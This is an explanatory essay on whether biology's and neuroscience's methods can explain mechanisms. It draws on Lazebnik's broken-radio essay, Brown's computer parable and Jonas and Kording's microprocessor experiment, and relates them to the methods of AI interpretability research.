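# Can biology's methods explain a mechanism? The radio essay, the microprocessor experiment and AI interpretability

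## What counts as understanding a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Many of its methods resemble those of the life sciences, especially neuroscience. Researchers record the activity of single units, disable parts to see what fails, and trace connections. The dispute over whether such methods can explain how a system works is older than the field. In 2002 the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik doubted that biologists using their usual approach could repair a radio. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods for analysing brain data to a computer chip whose workings engineers already knew.

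The dispute depends on what one means by understanding a mechanism. Suppose an investigator receives a mechanical cash register without a manual. She takes it apart, lists every wheel, spring and lever, and draws how they fit together. Then she rebuilds it many times, leaving out a different part each time, and records what goes wrong. Sometimes the drawer stays shut or the keys jam, and sometimes the missing part seems to make no difference. Even with these records, she cannot say how the machine calculates a total.

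### Description, causal relevance and causal role

One small lever inside the register illustrates what she lacks. It sits between the units wheel and the tens wheel, and it moves on some sales but not others. This is a description because it records which parts exist, where they are and how their activity correlates with the behaviour of the whole.

A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the mechanism's behaviour. When the investigator removes the lever and enters 27 and 15, the register shows 32 instead of 42. So the lever matters, but this result fits several accounts of what it does. It might keep the tens wheel from slipping back a step, or the register might need it only for larger sums.

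A part's causal role is the operation it performs. The lever carries, which means it pushes the tens wheel forward by one whenever the units wheel passes from nine to zero. Removing the lever would distinguish this account from its rivals. If the lever carries, 50 plus 40 should still come out right without it, because no column goes past nine, but 8 plus 5 should show 3. If the lever kept the tens wheel from slipping, removing it would make 50 plus 40 show 80. If the lever mattered only for larger sums, 8 plus 5 would still come out right without it.

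Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish relevance from role in both brains and neural networks. They ask researchers to name the operation they are proposing, then derive where and when an effect should appear and what should stay the same. In their zebra finch example, the bird's singing breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence one song region in its brain, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song worsens for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so the immediate loss of song is poor evidence about what the region itself does.

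Descriptions can also mislead because a system may contain information it does not use. Hu and colleagues report that researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but that only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

Even a full list of roles would leave out how the parts work together. In mice, neurons in both halves of the anterior lateral motor cortex become active before a planned movement. In 2016, Li and colleagues silenced one half, and its activity quickly recovered once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other. From here on, mechanistic understanding means knowing which parts a system has, what operation each performs and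 how their organisation produces the behaviour.

### Four tests of understanding

People can feel sure of an explanation that is wrong, so the debate needs some outward sign of understanding. Participants have relied on four.

One test of whether someone understands a system is whether they can fix a broken copy, an idea Jonas and Kording attribute to Lazebnik. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of neuroscience and interpretability, propose a similar test for AI. They write that because AI is an engineering discipline, the best measure of understanding is probably a better ability to fix existing systems or train new ones. Repair is a useful test because it is hard to pass with a plausible explanation alone. However, someone could pass it without understanding the machine, by swapping parts until it works, or fail it despite having a sound account. They also point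 out that a network may compensate for a change to one component, and that a cause found for one set of inputs may not hold for another, because different mechanisms can perform the same function.

**Replacing a part with a substitute.** By this standard, which Jonas and Kording describe for brain regions, an investigator understands a part when she can state its inputs, transformation and outputs precisely enough that a synthetic component could replace it. They note that some neuroengineers are pursuing this for the senses and for memory. In the register, a small motor built to do the carrying would meet the standard, but a spare lever from the manufacturer would not. The standard's weakness is that a substitute can produce the same outputs in a different way. A pocket calculator hidden in the register's case would give correct totals without explaining how the wheels produce them. Ayonrinde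 and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match.

**Predicting the effect of a new intervention.** *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Prediction alone is a weak requirement. Anyone with a long record of past sales could guess tomorrow's totals on an intact mechanical cash register, but the record would be little help in predicting which sums would come out wrong if a tooth were filed off the units wheel. The test should therefore use an intervention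 that played no part in forming the account of the mechanism.

**Explaining at Marr's three levels.** The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents information and the steps it uses to transform it. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr and colleagues also use a cash register as an example. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it could use decimal, binary or Roman numerals; with decimals, it adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it could use gears or silicon.

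Each level constrains the others but does not determine them. A small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People might do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers knew what problem the network was solving, but according to Sharkey and colleagues they understood its algorithm only in retrospect. Working from structure to function is also difficult. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow gave the example of a wing, whose structure would baffle anyone who did not know that birds fly.

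Marr's scheme has critics. György Buzsáki, also a neuroscientist, would rather begin with the hardware than with everyday terms such as "memory", which may not correspond to anything the brain does. He and his colleagues concede that researchers can draw the boundaries between levels in different places. A false explanation can also contain everything the levels require, so someone still has to check an explanation by repair, replacement or prediction.

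### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on gives out

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and a is the unit's activation. The activations change with every input. The weights stay fixed once training is over. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights, over a large number of examples, until the outputs improve. Developers design this procedure, and nobody writes the steps by which the finished network solves a task.

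A language model is a network that predicts text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how it works in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Components called attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

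Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can repeat any experiment exactly and can intervene at any point, yet still struggle to understand the network. In Marr's terms, they know the implementation but not the algorithm.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand the mechanisms inside AI models, but they use the field's name loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires that the work examine a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. Methods that only find correlations can still help, since they may suggest where to intervene. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

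The obvious parts are the single units, and early researchers began there. They found that many units are polysemantic: one unit responds to several concepts that seem to have nothing to do with each other. Attention has since moved to features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or output. A direction here is a fixed pattern across many units. If h is the list of activations in one layer, the simplest theory holds that

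h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is a feature and each α is the strength of that feature on the current input. The superposition hypothesis adds that a layer can hold many more features than it has units, by letting their patterns overlap. This would account for polysemantic units, although Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis and that polysemantic units can arise in other ways.

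Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. These tools have extracted millions of features from large language models. The results need careful interpretation because the same activity can be split into features in more than one way. Hu and colleagues conclude that features found this way are underdetermined as mechanisms.

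A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out one task. For example, a language model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified a group of interacting attention heads behind this ability. Researchers who describe a circuit are therefore making a claim about both what its components do and how they are organised. That claim can be correct but cover only part of the computation, a limitation that Barez and colleagues note for circuit discovery in general.

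### Methods with a counterpart in the life sciences

| Life sciences | Neural networks | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Ablation | Disables a part and records which behaviour is lost |
| Tuning curve | Top-activating examples | Finds which inputs a unit responds to |
| Pattern decoding | Probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a property from the activity of many units |
| Matrix factorisation | Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites the activity of many units as a sum of recurring patterns |
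| Microstimulation | Steering | Raises or lowers activity and observes the behaviour |
| Connectome | Weights | Obtains the map of connections between units |

Interpretability researchers took some of these methods, or the ideas behind them, from neuroscience. The link is best documented for sparse autoencoders, which Barez and colleagues trace to decades of work on sparse coding, including Olshausen and Field's 1996 model of cells in the visual cortex. Sparse autoencoders are less closely related to matrix factorisation, since neuroscientists who simplify their recordings normally look for fewer patterns than there are neurons, while researchers using sparse autoencoders look for more.

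According to Sharkey and colleagues, early studies of single units drew on the "neuron doctrine", the assumption that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. The two techniques in the table differ in how much of a unit's activity they show. A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity over a whole range of some property, such as the angle of a line. A list of top-activating examples shows only the inputs that produce the strongest response, so it doesn't show what moderate activity means.

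Steering takes its general outlook from neuroscience. He and colleagues report that representation engineering, which locates and edits concepts in a network's activity, drew on a view in neuroscience that explains cognition by the joint activity of whole populations of neurons. Steering also resembles microstimulation in its procedure, and the resemblance is easy to see in *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025). The work uses CorText, a system that produces language from brain scans. When its developers raised the scan values at the 1% of locations that respond most selectively to faces, the captions mentioned people more often, even for scenes without any. The developers changed the scan data, not the brain, so the result concerns what CorText does with a scan.

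Probes have a separate origin in language processing, where researchers developed them to find out whether a network's activity contained information about grammar. But the technique is the same one neuroscientists call decoding, and He and colleagues find the same weakness in both: the classifier may pick up a property the system never uses.

Ablating part of a neural network and lesioning part of a brain follow the same logic, which is to disable a part and see what changes. Any mechanic could arrive at this unaided, so the comparison holds even if one method didn't come from the other. In both cases, the remaining parts can compensate for the damage. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers ablate an attention head, later components can make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Networks also allow a finer experiment called activation patching, in which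 researchers copy internal activity from one run into another to see which components change the output. This is mostly not yet possible in living brains.

A neural network's weights are similar but not equivalent to a connectome, the map of a nervous system's neurons and connections, and the network researcher has the easier task. Neuroscientists had to reconstruct the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, and the complete map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. Jonas and Kording add that a wiring diagram of a brain would not include what each neuron does with its inputs. Developers of a neural network know from the start exactly how strong every connection is and what every unit does with its inputs.

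## The thought experiment: a biologist and a broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. When he set up his first laboratory, researchers were finding new components of the process almost every week, and he feared that nothing would be left for him to discover. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he recalls that an older colleague, David Papermaster, told him not to worry.

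Papermaster had watched many fields follow the same course. At first a few scientists discuss an obscure problem at their leisure. Then a surprising discovery suggests that studying the problem could lead to a cure. Money and people pour in, and researchers produce clear models that seem to explain everything. Later the models and most attempts to develop drugs fail, but researchers keep publishing. By 2002 biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, and Lazebnik thought his field had reached this stage. He calls the result David's paradox: "the more facts we learn the less we understand the process we study".

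Lazebnik saw the same pattern in research on single molecules. Biologists had published more than 23,000 papers on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, yet its function seemed to be growing more mysterious. Counting papers cannot show that understanding fell, since a field can also look more confusing after researchers give up a simple but wrong model. But because the pattern was so general, Lazebnik suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems.

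To find the flaw, Lazebnik followed his school mathematics teacher's advice and tried the approach on a problem with a known solution. Such a problem has a ground truth, a correct account of the system known independently of the method being tested. He chose a broken transistor radio that his wife had brought from Russia. Like a signalling pathway, the chain of reactions that carries a message through a cell, a radio converts a signal from one form to another. His radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex pathway has molecules. He then imagined how biologists would try to repair it if they knew only that it should play music.

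### The imagined research programme

The biologists first raise money for a large supply of identical working radios to compare with the broken one, much as real biologists use genetically uniform mice. They open the radios and sort the parts by appearance into families of square metal objects, round colourful objects with two legs, and round objects with three legs. The sorting parodies the habit of classifying proteins by their structure before anyone knows what they do. The biologists also change the colours of the parts, which barely affects the music but produces many papers and a lively debate.

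The biologists have more success when they remove parts one at a time. Researchers do the same in a gene knockout, disabling one gene and looking for changes in the organism. The biologists also shoot radios at close range with metal particles, keep the ones that malfunction and look for the damaged part. Geneticists similarly cause random mutations with chemicals or radiation, pick out the abnormal animals and trace the gene responsible.

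A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component, or Src. Src is the only link between the rest of the radio and a long extendable object, which the biologists name the Most Important Component, or Mic. (Src is also the name of a real cancer gene, and Mic sounds like another, Myc.) In further studies, the biologists establish that Mic has to be metal and works better when it is longer, which gives them an evolutionary explanation for why it extends.

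Then a graduate student discovers a graphite object that the radio also needs, names it the Really Important Component, or Ric, and shows that the music can play without Mic. The two camps argue because some radios need Mic while others that look identical need Ric. Finally, someone finds a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs, and the switch becomes known as the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

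Anyone who knew radios would probably recognise a set with two antennas and a switch between wavebands. The biologists in this dispute all have correct experimental results, but they go wrong by asking which part matters most, because the answer depends on the position of the switch. Neuroscientists face this problem in practice. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) points out that different circuits can produce the same behaviour and that one circuit can produce several behaviours, so intervening on circuits is not enough to fully understand the brain's role in behaviour.

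The rest of the programme deals with connections. Some biologists crush the radios and record which components turn up on the same fragment, as evidence that those components interact. Biochemists do the same when they break cells open and see which proteins come out together. Other biologists cut a component's connections, one at a time or in combination. Lazebnik names the method he is parodying here, alanine scanning, in which researchers replace the building blocks of a protein, usually one at a time, with a simple one called alanine to see which ones matter. By the end, the biologists have a catalogue of parts, a map of the connections and a record of what happens when any part is missing, which is as much as the investigator in the previous section knew about her cash register.

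### Burnt parts and mistuned parts

Lazebnik accepts that this knowledge would sometimes be enough to repair a radio. Suppose a cylinder is red in the working radios, but in the broken one it is black and smells of burnt paint. Replacing it will probably fix the radio. He thinks successes like this explain why drug companies keep asking for a "target", a single faulty molecule that causes a disease.

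Lazebnik's radio also has adjustable parts, like all living cells. When several of these are out of adjustment, the radio fails even though every part looks normal and is connected correctly. Lazebnik compares the biologists' chances of repairing it to a monkey's chances of typing a Burns poem.

He gives no figures, so the following example is an illustration of the point and not his own. A simple radio can select a station with a coil and a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Together they respond most strongly to one frequency:

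f = 1/(2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil (how strongly it opposes changes in current) and C is the capacitance of the capacitor (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). With L = 200 microhenries and C = 127 picofarads, the circuit receives about 1,000 kHz. If the capacitor ages and drifts to 140 picofarads, the circuit receives about 951 kHz, and the listener loses the station.

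The biologists' records don't help them find the fault. The drifted capacitor has the same colour and the same two connections as before. Removing either the capacitor or the coil from a working radio makes the station disappear, which shows that both parts matter. These experiments would give the same result in a radio whose capacitor had drifted, so they cannot show which value is wrong.

An engineer who finds the circuit responding at 951 kHz can work out from the formula that the product of L and C is about 10% too large. The coil could be the cause, since a coil of about 220 microhenries with the original capacitor would give the same frequency. So she measures both parts, compares them with the values on the circuit diagram and finds that the capacitor has drifted. She can repair the radio without replacing the capacitor by adjusting the coil to about 181 microhenries, so that the circuit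 receives 1,000 kHz again. She could never work out this repair from a record of what happens when each part is missing, because it depends on how the two parts work together.

If only one capacitor were faulty, the biologists could fix the radio by swapping in parts from a working one until it played again. Lazebnik's case is harder because several parts are out of tune. If either of two faults is enough to keep the radio silent, swapping one part at a time and putting the old one back after each failure will never work. The biologists could eventually bring back the music by leaving every spare part in place, but they would have repaired the radio without understanding it.

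### The missing language

Lazebnik is nearly certain that an engineer, or even a trained repairman, could fix the radio. He attributes the difference to language. Biologists typically draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows. Their written claims are no more exact. He cites the claim that a "balance" between proteins that promote and prevent cell death "appears to control" whether a cell survives. Such a claim makes no clear prediction that an experiment could contradict.

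Engineers draw circuit diagrams with standard symbols and fixed rules, so anyone with the training reads a diagram the same way. They can spot a familiar unit, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. The diagram also gives the key value of each component, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, so engineers can calculate what the circuit will do. Lazebnik argues that biology's lack of such a language causes David's paradox. People can track only so many variables, so beyond a certain number of components only a genius can understand a system without formal tools. Engineering has few geniuses too, but a shared language lets engineers combine the work of many people.

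Lazebnik acknowledges that the idea was not new. Ludwig von Bertalanffy had developed a general theory of systems 60 years earlier because the complexity of living things fascinated him. Lazebnik wanted a biological counterpart to BASIC, the simple programming language that made beginners comfortable with computers. The notations available in 2002 were either not quantitative or too new to judge. Michael (2025), in *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?*, links Lazebnik's appeal to the later development of ontologies, the controlled vocabularies that biologists use for their data, although a vocabulary alone does not provide values for calculations.

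Some biologists object that cells are too complex for an engineer's methods. Lazebnik replies that an approach that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. He adds that things look less complex to people who understand them. The inside of his radio, for example, would overwhelm most biologists but not an engineer. He also points out that engineers can design and test an entire aircraft on a computer. His reply is a good argument against the biologists' methods, but it does not show that an engineer's methods would work on a cell. The engineers who simulate an aircraft also chose its parts, and they could choose ones whose behaviour they knew how to calculate.

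He answers the objection that cells are fundamentally different from machines with the history of urea. Two centuries ago, scientists believed that only a vital force in living things could produce organic chemicals, and they were shocked when a chemist made urea from inorganic materials. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks cells are special without saying why. However, a more specific difference is that cells evolved and nobody designed them.

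In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, Kamoun (2017) builds his reply on this difference. He imagines aliens who understand every chip and signal in a smartphone but cannot explain why the letters on its keyboard follow the QWERTY order. They make progress only when one of them compares phones with different layouts and finds old typewriters in an antique shop. He argues that good biologists likewise compare many slightly different organisms instead of dissecting one model.

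Kamoun's example concerns how the phone came to have its layout. A repairer could fix a dead key without knowing that history, so the example shows a limit on what engineering can explain more than on what it can repair. He also argues that biologists can usefully edit genomes with only a superficial understanding of the organism, as programmers can write apps without understanding a phone's hardware. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Lazebnik's complaint, which was about understanding.

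People who try to engineer living things have also found limits to the comparison with electronics. *A pilot oral history of plant synthetic biology* (2024) reports interviews with founders of the field, which designs new biological functions for plants. All of them considered the picture of cells as circuit boards useful but limited, and even conceptually dangerous. One of them, Nicola Patron, found it helpful for thinking in a new way but warned that it would soon break down.

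Lazebnik has a stronger answer to the objection that biologists know too little about cells to describe them formally. He argues that researchers find out what they are missing by writing a formal description. Biochemists used to compare the measured rates and concentrations in a chemical process with the values they had calculated. If the two disagreed, a step was missing, and looking for it could lead them to a new enzyme. The tuning circuit supports his argument, because without the formula the biologists have no particular reason to measure a capacitor's capacitance instead of its colour.

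### Is language the real difference?

Some later researchers agree with him. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) repeats that formal language is the most important difference between the biologist and the engineer, and applies the lesson to research on tinnitus. But the engineer in the story also knows what a radio is for, how radio waves carry sound and what each kind of component does, while the biologists know only that the box should play music. Because they differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference explains the engineer's success.

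The tuning example suggests that much of the engineer's advantage is theory, since the resonance formula is physics. Someone who knew the formula could express it in ordinary English and repair the radio, while someone who had learned every symbol in a circuit diagram could still have no idea why a coil and a capacitor select a station. Lazebnik could reply that his formal language includes the mathematics, but then "language" covers most of what other people call theory, and his diagnosis is hard to tell apart from the claim that biologists lack a good theory of cells. Jonas and Kording consider better theory the most obvious thing that could have helped them with their chip, since an investigator who knows that a chip contains adders can look for them.

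The engineer may also have a diagram of the radio itself. Lazebnik prints a circuit diagram in his essay, but he admits it is for a different radio. He had lost the right one, which he says partly explains why his radio is still broken. The joke weakens his case a little, because a formal language lets people write down what is in a device but doesn't tell them what is there. Biologists have to find that out for themselves, while a radio's manufacturer already knows.

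In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, published the same year (2002), the engineers Bird and Layzell report an experiment that separates some of these advantages. They used a computer program to produce circuits that nobody designed. The program connected ten transistors in different ways, tested the resulting circuits in real hardware, and varied and recombined the best ones over many generations. The aim was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit with a regularly repeating output. Ten of the twenty runs came within 1% of the target frequency.

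The engineers knew circuit theory and the standard notation, but they had trouble explaining how these oscillators worked. When they replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

Other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were in effect radios, amplifying radio signals from nearby computers and using the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits had stopped working whenever someone unplugged the oscilloscope, the instrument that measured their output. The oscilloscope had given the circuits an electrical path to ground, and a simulation with a resistor in its place worked.

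Schultz (2023), who moved from electrical engineering to microbiology, notes in *mSphere of Influence* that these engineers fell back on the methods of Lazebnik's biologists and began unplugging things, but quickly found the radio's parts once they recognised it as a radio. He concludes that biology will need a new language because evolved systems are not neatly organised into modules.

The experiment also suggests that an engineer's knowledge is most useful when designers have given each part a fixed role and shielded it from the others, as they do in ordinary electronics. In the evolved circuits, anything that affected the output could become part of the mechanism, including the switches on the board and the equipment on the bench. Circuit theory still helped, because unplugging the oscilloscope showed only that it mattered, and the researchers needed theory to propose what it did and to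 test the proposal. A trained neural network, whose internal steps nobody wrote, resembles the evolved circuits more than it does Lazebnik's radio.

### Neuroscientists and a computer

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) applies the same idea to brain research. Brown trained in engineering as well as neuroscience and psychology. In his story, several neuroscientists come across a computer, and each studies it with the methods of a different speciality.

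One scientist puts an EEG cap, which normally records electrical activity through the scalp, on the computer's main circuit board. She finds higher voltages at the disk controller whenever the computer uses its hard disk. Others build a camera that measures the heat from each part, as a stand-in for brain imaging. They find that arithmetic heats the processor and that opening a file involves a network of processor, memory, disk controller and disk. They also find a "resting network" in the idle computer. They don't know that the computer is moving data between memory and disk and checking its own temperature.

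The researchers use the heat camera to compare 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers. Activity in the processor and the controller is less closely linked in the second group. As with the burnt cylinder, this comparison lets them diagnose the same fault in other computers without knowing what a disk controller does.

Next, a neurophysiologist pushes a fine electrode into the processor, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and concludes that this area represents numbers. The spot is actually part of the circuits that do arithmetic, and it is active when one particular binary digit is on. Finally, a neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers with hammer damage and selects the few with display problems. Their damage overlaps at the video card, so she concludes that the display needs the video card. She is right, but she still doesn't know how the card produces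 a picture.

Brown's diagnosis differs from Lazebnik's. He points out that neuroscientists already have many formal mathematical models, but he thinks they lack a common theory of how the brain's parts work together, comparable to circuit theory in engineering. They could use such a theory to make predictions and interpret their results. He wants every neuroscientist to learn to read models and experiments to test specific proposals about mechanisms. But he does not dismiss the existing methods, and he credits molecular biology with many, perhaps all, of the drugs on the market.

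Other neuroscientists had raised the same worry before him. Jonas and Kording list Mel's *In the brain, the model is the goal* (2000) among the earlier versions of the thought experiment. Carandini argued in an editorial, summarised by the neuroscience blog xcorr in *Big ideas* (2012), that the step from circuits to behaviour is too large. He argued that neuroscientists should look for computations in between, much as algorithms and operating systems help explain a computer. In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (2009), Marom, Meir and colleagues built a Lego robot steered by the order in which eight cultured brain cells first fired. An analysis that ignored this order and counted only the network's total firing over time could still identify which of the robot's two sensors had sent the signal with about 90% accuracy.

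Lazebnik and Brown invented both their stories and the experimental results in them, so their scientists were always going to fail. An invented case can still prove that a certain kind of evidence cannot settle a question. For example, two radios can have the same parts and wiring, and stop working when the same parts are removed, yet receive different stations. More evidence about parts, wiring and removals would not tell them apart. This argument does not apply to other kinds of evidence, such as the rates and concentrations that biochemists measure. Lazebnik also concedes that his metaphor may exaggerate the weakness of purely experimental work.

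A story also can't show how often real faults resemble the burnt cylinder rather than the drifted capacitor. The robot is better evidence about real methods because the analysis could have failed. With two sensors, guessing would have been right about half the time. Jonas and Kording ran a much larger test of this kind by applying a range of neuroscience methods to a simulated chip.

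## The controlled experiment: neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have no ground truth for checking their methods of studying the brain. On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Eric Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers lack the data to tell whether an algorithm will be useful, and can't tell whether the data will be useful because they can't test the algorithm. He and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by studying a computer chip that engineers already understood at every level. They studied its wiring, damaged it and recorded its activity, as neuroscientists do with laboratory animals.

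The chip was the MOS 6502, which a small team designed in the 1970s. This chip or a nearly identical one ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Its designers drew the layout by hand, so there was no digital plan to copy. James, Silverman and Silverman worked out the wiring from photographs, as they describe in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010). They photographed the chip's surface, stripped the chip down to its lowest layer, photographed that too, and traced the shapes in each layer. They located every wire and transistor, the tiny electrical switch the chip is built from, by checking where the shapes overlapped. They made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected all 8 as they went.

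The resulting netlist is the chip's equivalent of a connectome. Jonas and Kording studied the 3,510 transistors in it that switch on and off. The mapping team inferred another 1,018, which only hold wires at a high voltage by default. A simulator based on the netlist gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, generating about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It runs about 1,000 clock cycles per second, while a real 6502 runs at least a million.

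Jonas and Kording used three video games as behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated 10 seconds of each, producing more than 250 frames of video per game. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and did not include the hardware for a joystick.

The chip should be easier to understand than a brain in several ways. It has one kind of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and researchers can record or change any part of it in simulation. Jonas and Kording consider it closer in scale and specialisation to the worm *C. elegans* than to a mouse.

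### What a right answer looks like

A program is a list of instructions stored in memory as numbers. The chip reads each instruction from memory, and a part called the decoder converts it into electrical signals that switch other parts on or off. If a game needs to add 10 points to a player's score, the first instruction might copy the score into a register, a small store inside the chip that holds one number from 0 to 255. The chip does most of its arithmetic on a register called the accumulator.

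The next instruction tells the chip to add 10. The decoder's signals connect the accumulator to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the two numbers and sends the result back to the accumulator. A few status bits record facts about the result, such as whether it was zero. A third instruction copies the new score back into memory. Throughout, a read-write signal indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. A clock keeps the steps in order with two alternating signals, one high while the other is low.

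The arithmetic unit adds in binary, where 1 plus 1 makes 10. It contains a row of one-bit adders, one for each digit. Each adder takes one digit from each number and any carry from the column to its right. Its sum is 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and it sends a carry to the next column if at least two are. The lever in the cash register did the same job in decimal. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1.

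Understanding the chip's mechanism means knowing this account, which most computer science students learn. It describes the chip mostly in terms of larger units, such as registers and adders, rather than individual transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether each method would bring an investigator closer to this account.

### Sorting transistors by their connections

Jonas and Kording analysed the wiring with an algorithm from their earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015). The algorithm extends a statistical model called the stochastic block model. It assumes that every unit belongs to a hidden type, and that the chance of two units connecting depends only on their types and the distance between them. For example, units of type A might connect only to nearby units of type B, while type B connects to type C at any distance. The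 algorithm searches for the types that best account for the connections on the map.

On 950 cells from a mouse retina, the algorithm produced groups that closely matched the broad classes anatomists use, but it found fewer groups than the 71 finer types anatomists had listed. The researchers then applied it to a region of the chip with three registers. One group contained transistors that store a value in time with the clock. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group controlled whether the registers took data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

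In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented these groups as a success because a computer architect would recognise them. Two years later they called the same result "superficially impressive" and said it left them nowhere near understanding the chip. Both verdicts are reasonable. The algorithm had found real regularities in the wiring, but a list of groups does not explain how a register takes part in a calculation. The algorithm also did not label the groups, so the researchers consulted the original circuit diagrams to find out what the transistors in each group did. An investigator with only the netlist would have had to work this out some other way.

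The word "type" could also mislead that investigator. In a retina, cells of different types differ physically, but the transistors on the chip's map are all the same physical kind, and their groups reflect where they sit in the circuit.

Jonas and Kording think connectomes have some use, since nobody could have built the simulator without one. But an investigator with a complete map of the chip may still not understand it. She could predict the effect of any damage by simulating the damaged chip, without knowing that the chip contains adders.

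### The Donkey Kong transistor

Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time. They forced the transistor's input high, so that it was always on, and then started each game. If the system failed to draw the first frame, they counted the game as lost.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games lost | 1,560 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
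| One game lost | 186 |
| No game lost | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

Damage to one of the 186 transistors in the third row might stop Donkey Kong but leave Space Invaders and Pitfall unaffected. A researcher who found a brain region with such a selective effect might well say that it was specialised for the behaviour. Jonas and Kording joke that perhaps there is a Donkey Kong transistor, but they call the finding "grossly misleading". No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. The transistors make up simple units such as adders, which any program can use.

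Suppose Donkey Kong subtracts one number from another while starting up, and the other two games do not. Damage to a transistor needed only for subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong alone, making the transistor look specific to that game. If the researchers had tried a fourth game that subtracts, it would have failed too, and the transistor would no longer have looked specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording expect their findings to transfer poorly to other games for this kind of reason. The experiment correctly shows that each of the 186 transistors is causally relevant to one game under the conditions of the test, but it does not establish what role the transistor plays.

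The other rows don't show what a transistor does either. The 1,560 transistors that every game needs could belong to the clock, the decoder or many other parts. A transistor in the last row may still be useful. The start-up code may never have used it, or it may only need to be on at the right moments, so leaving it on did no harm. The measure is also coarse, because a chip that drew the first frame and crashed on the second would have passed.

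These problems arose even though the lesions were cleaner than almost any possible in a brain, where damage often affects neighbouring tissue and other regions can take over from the damaged one. Jonas and Kording also considered larger lesions. Destroying the whole graphics chip would have shown roughly where the system produces its pictures, but they regard locating a function as only a first step towards understanding it.

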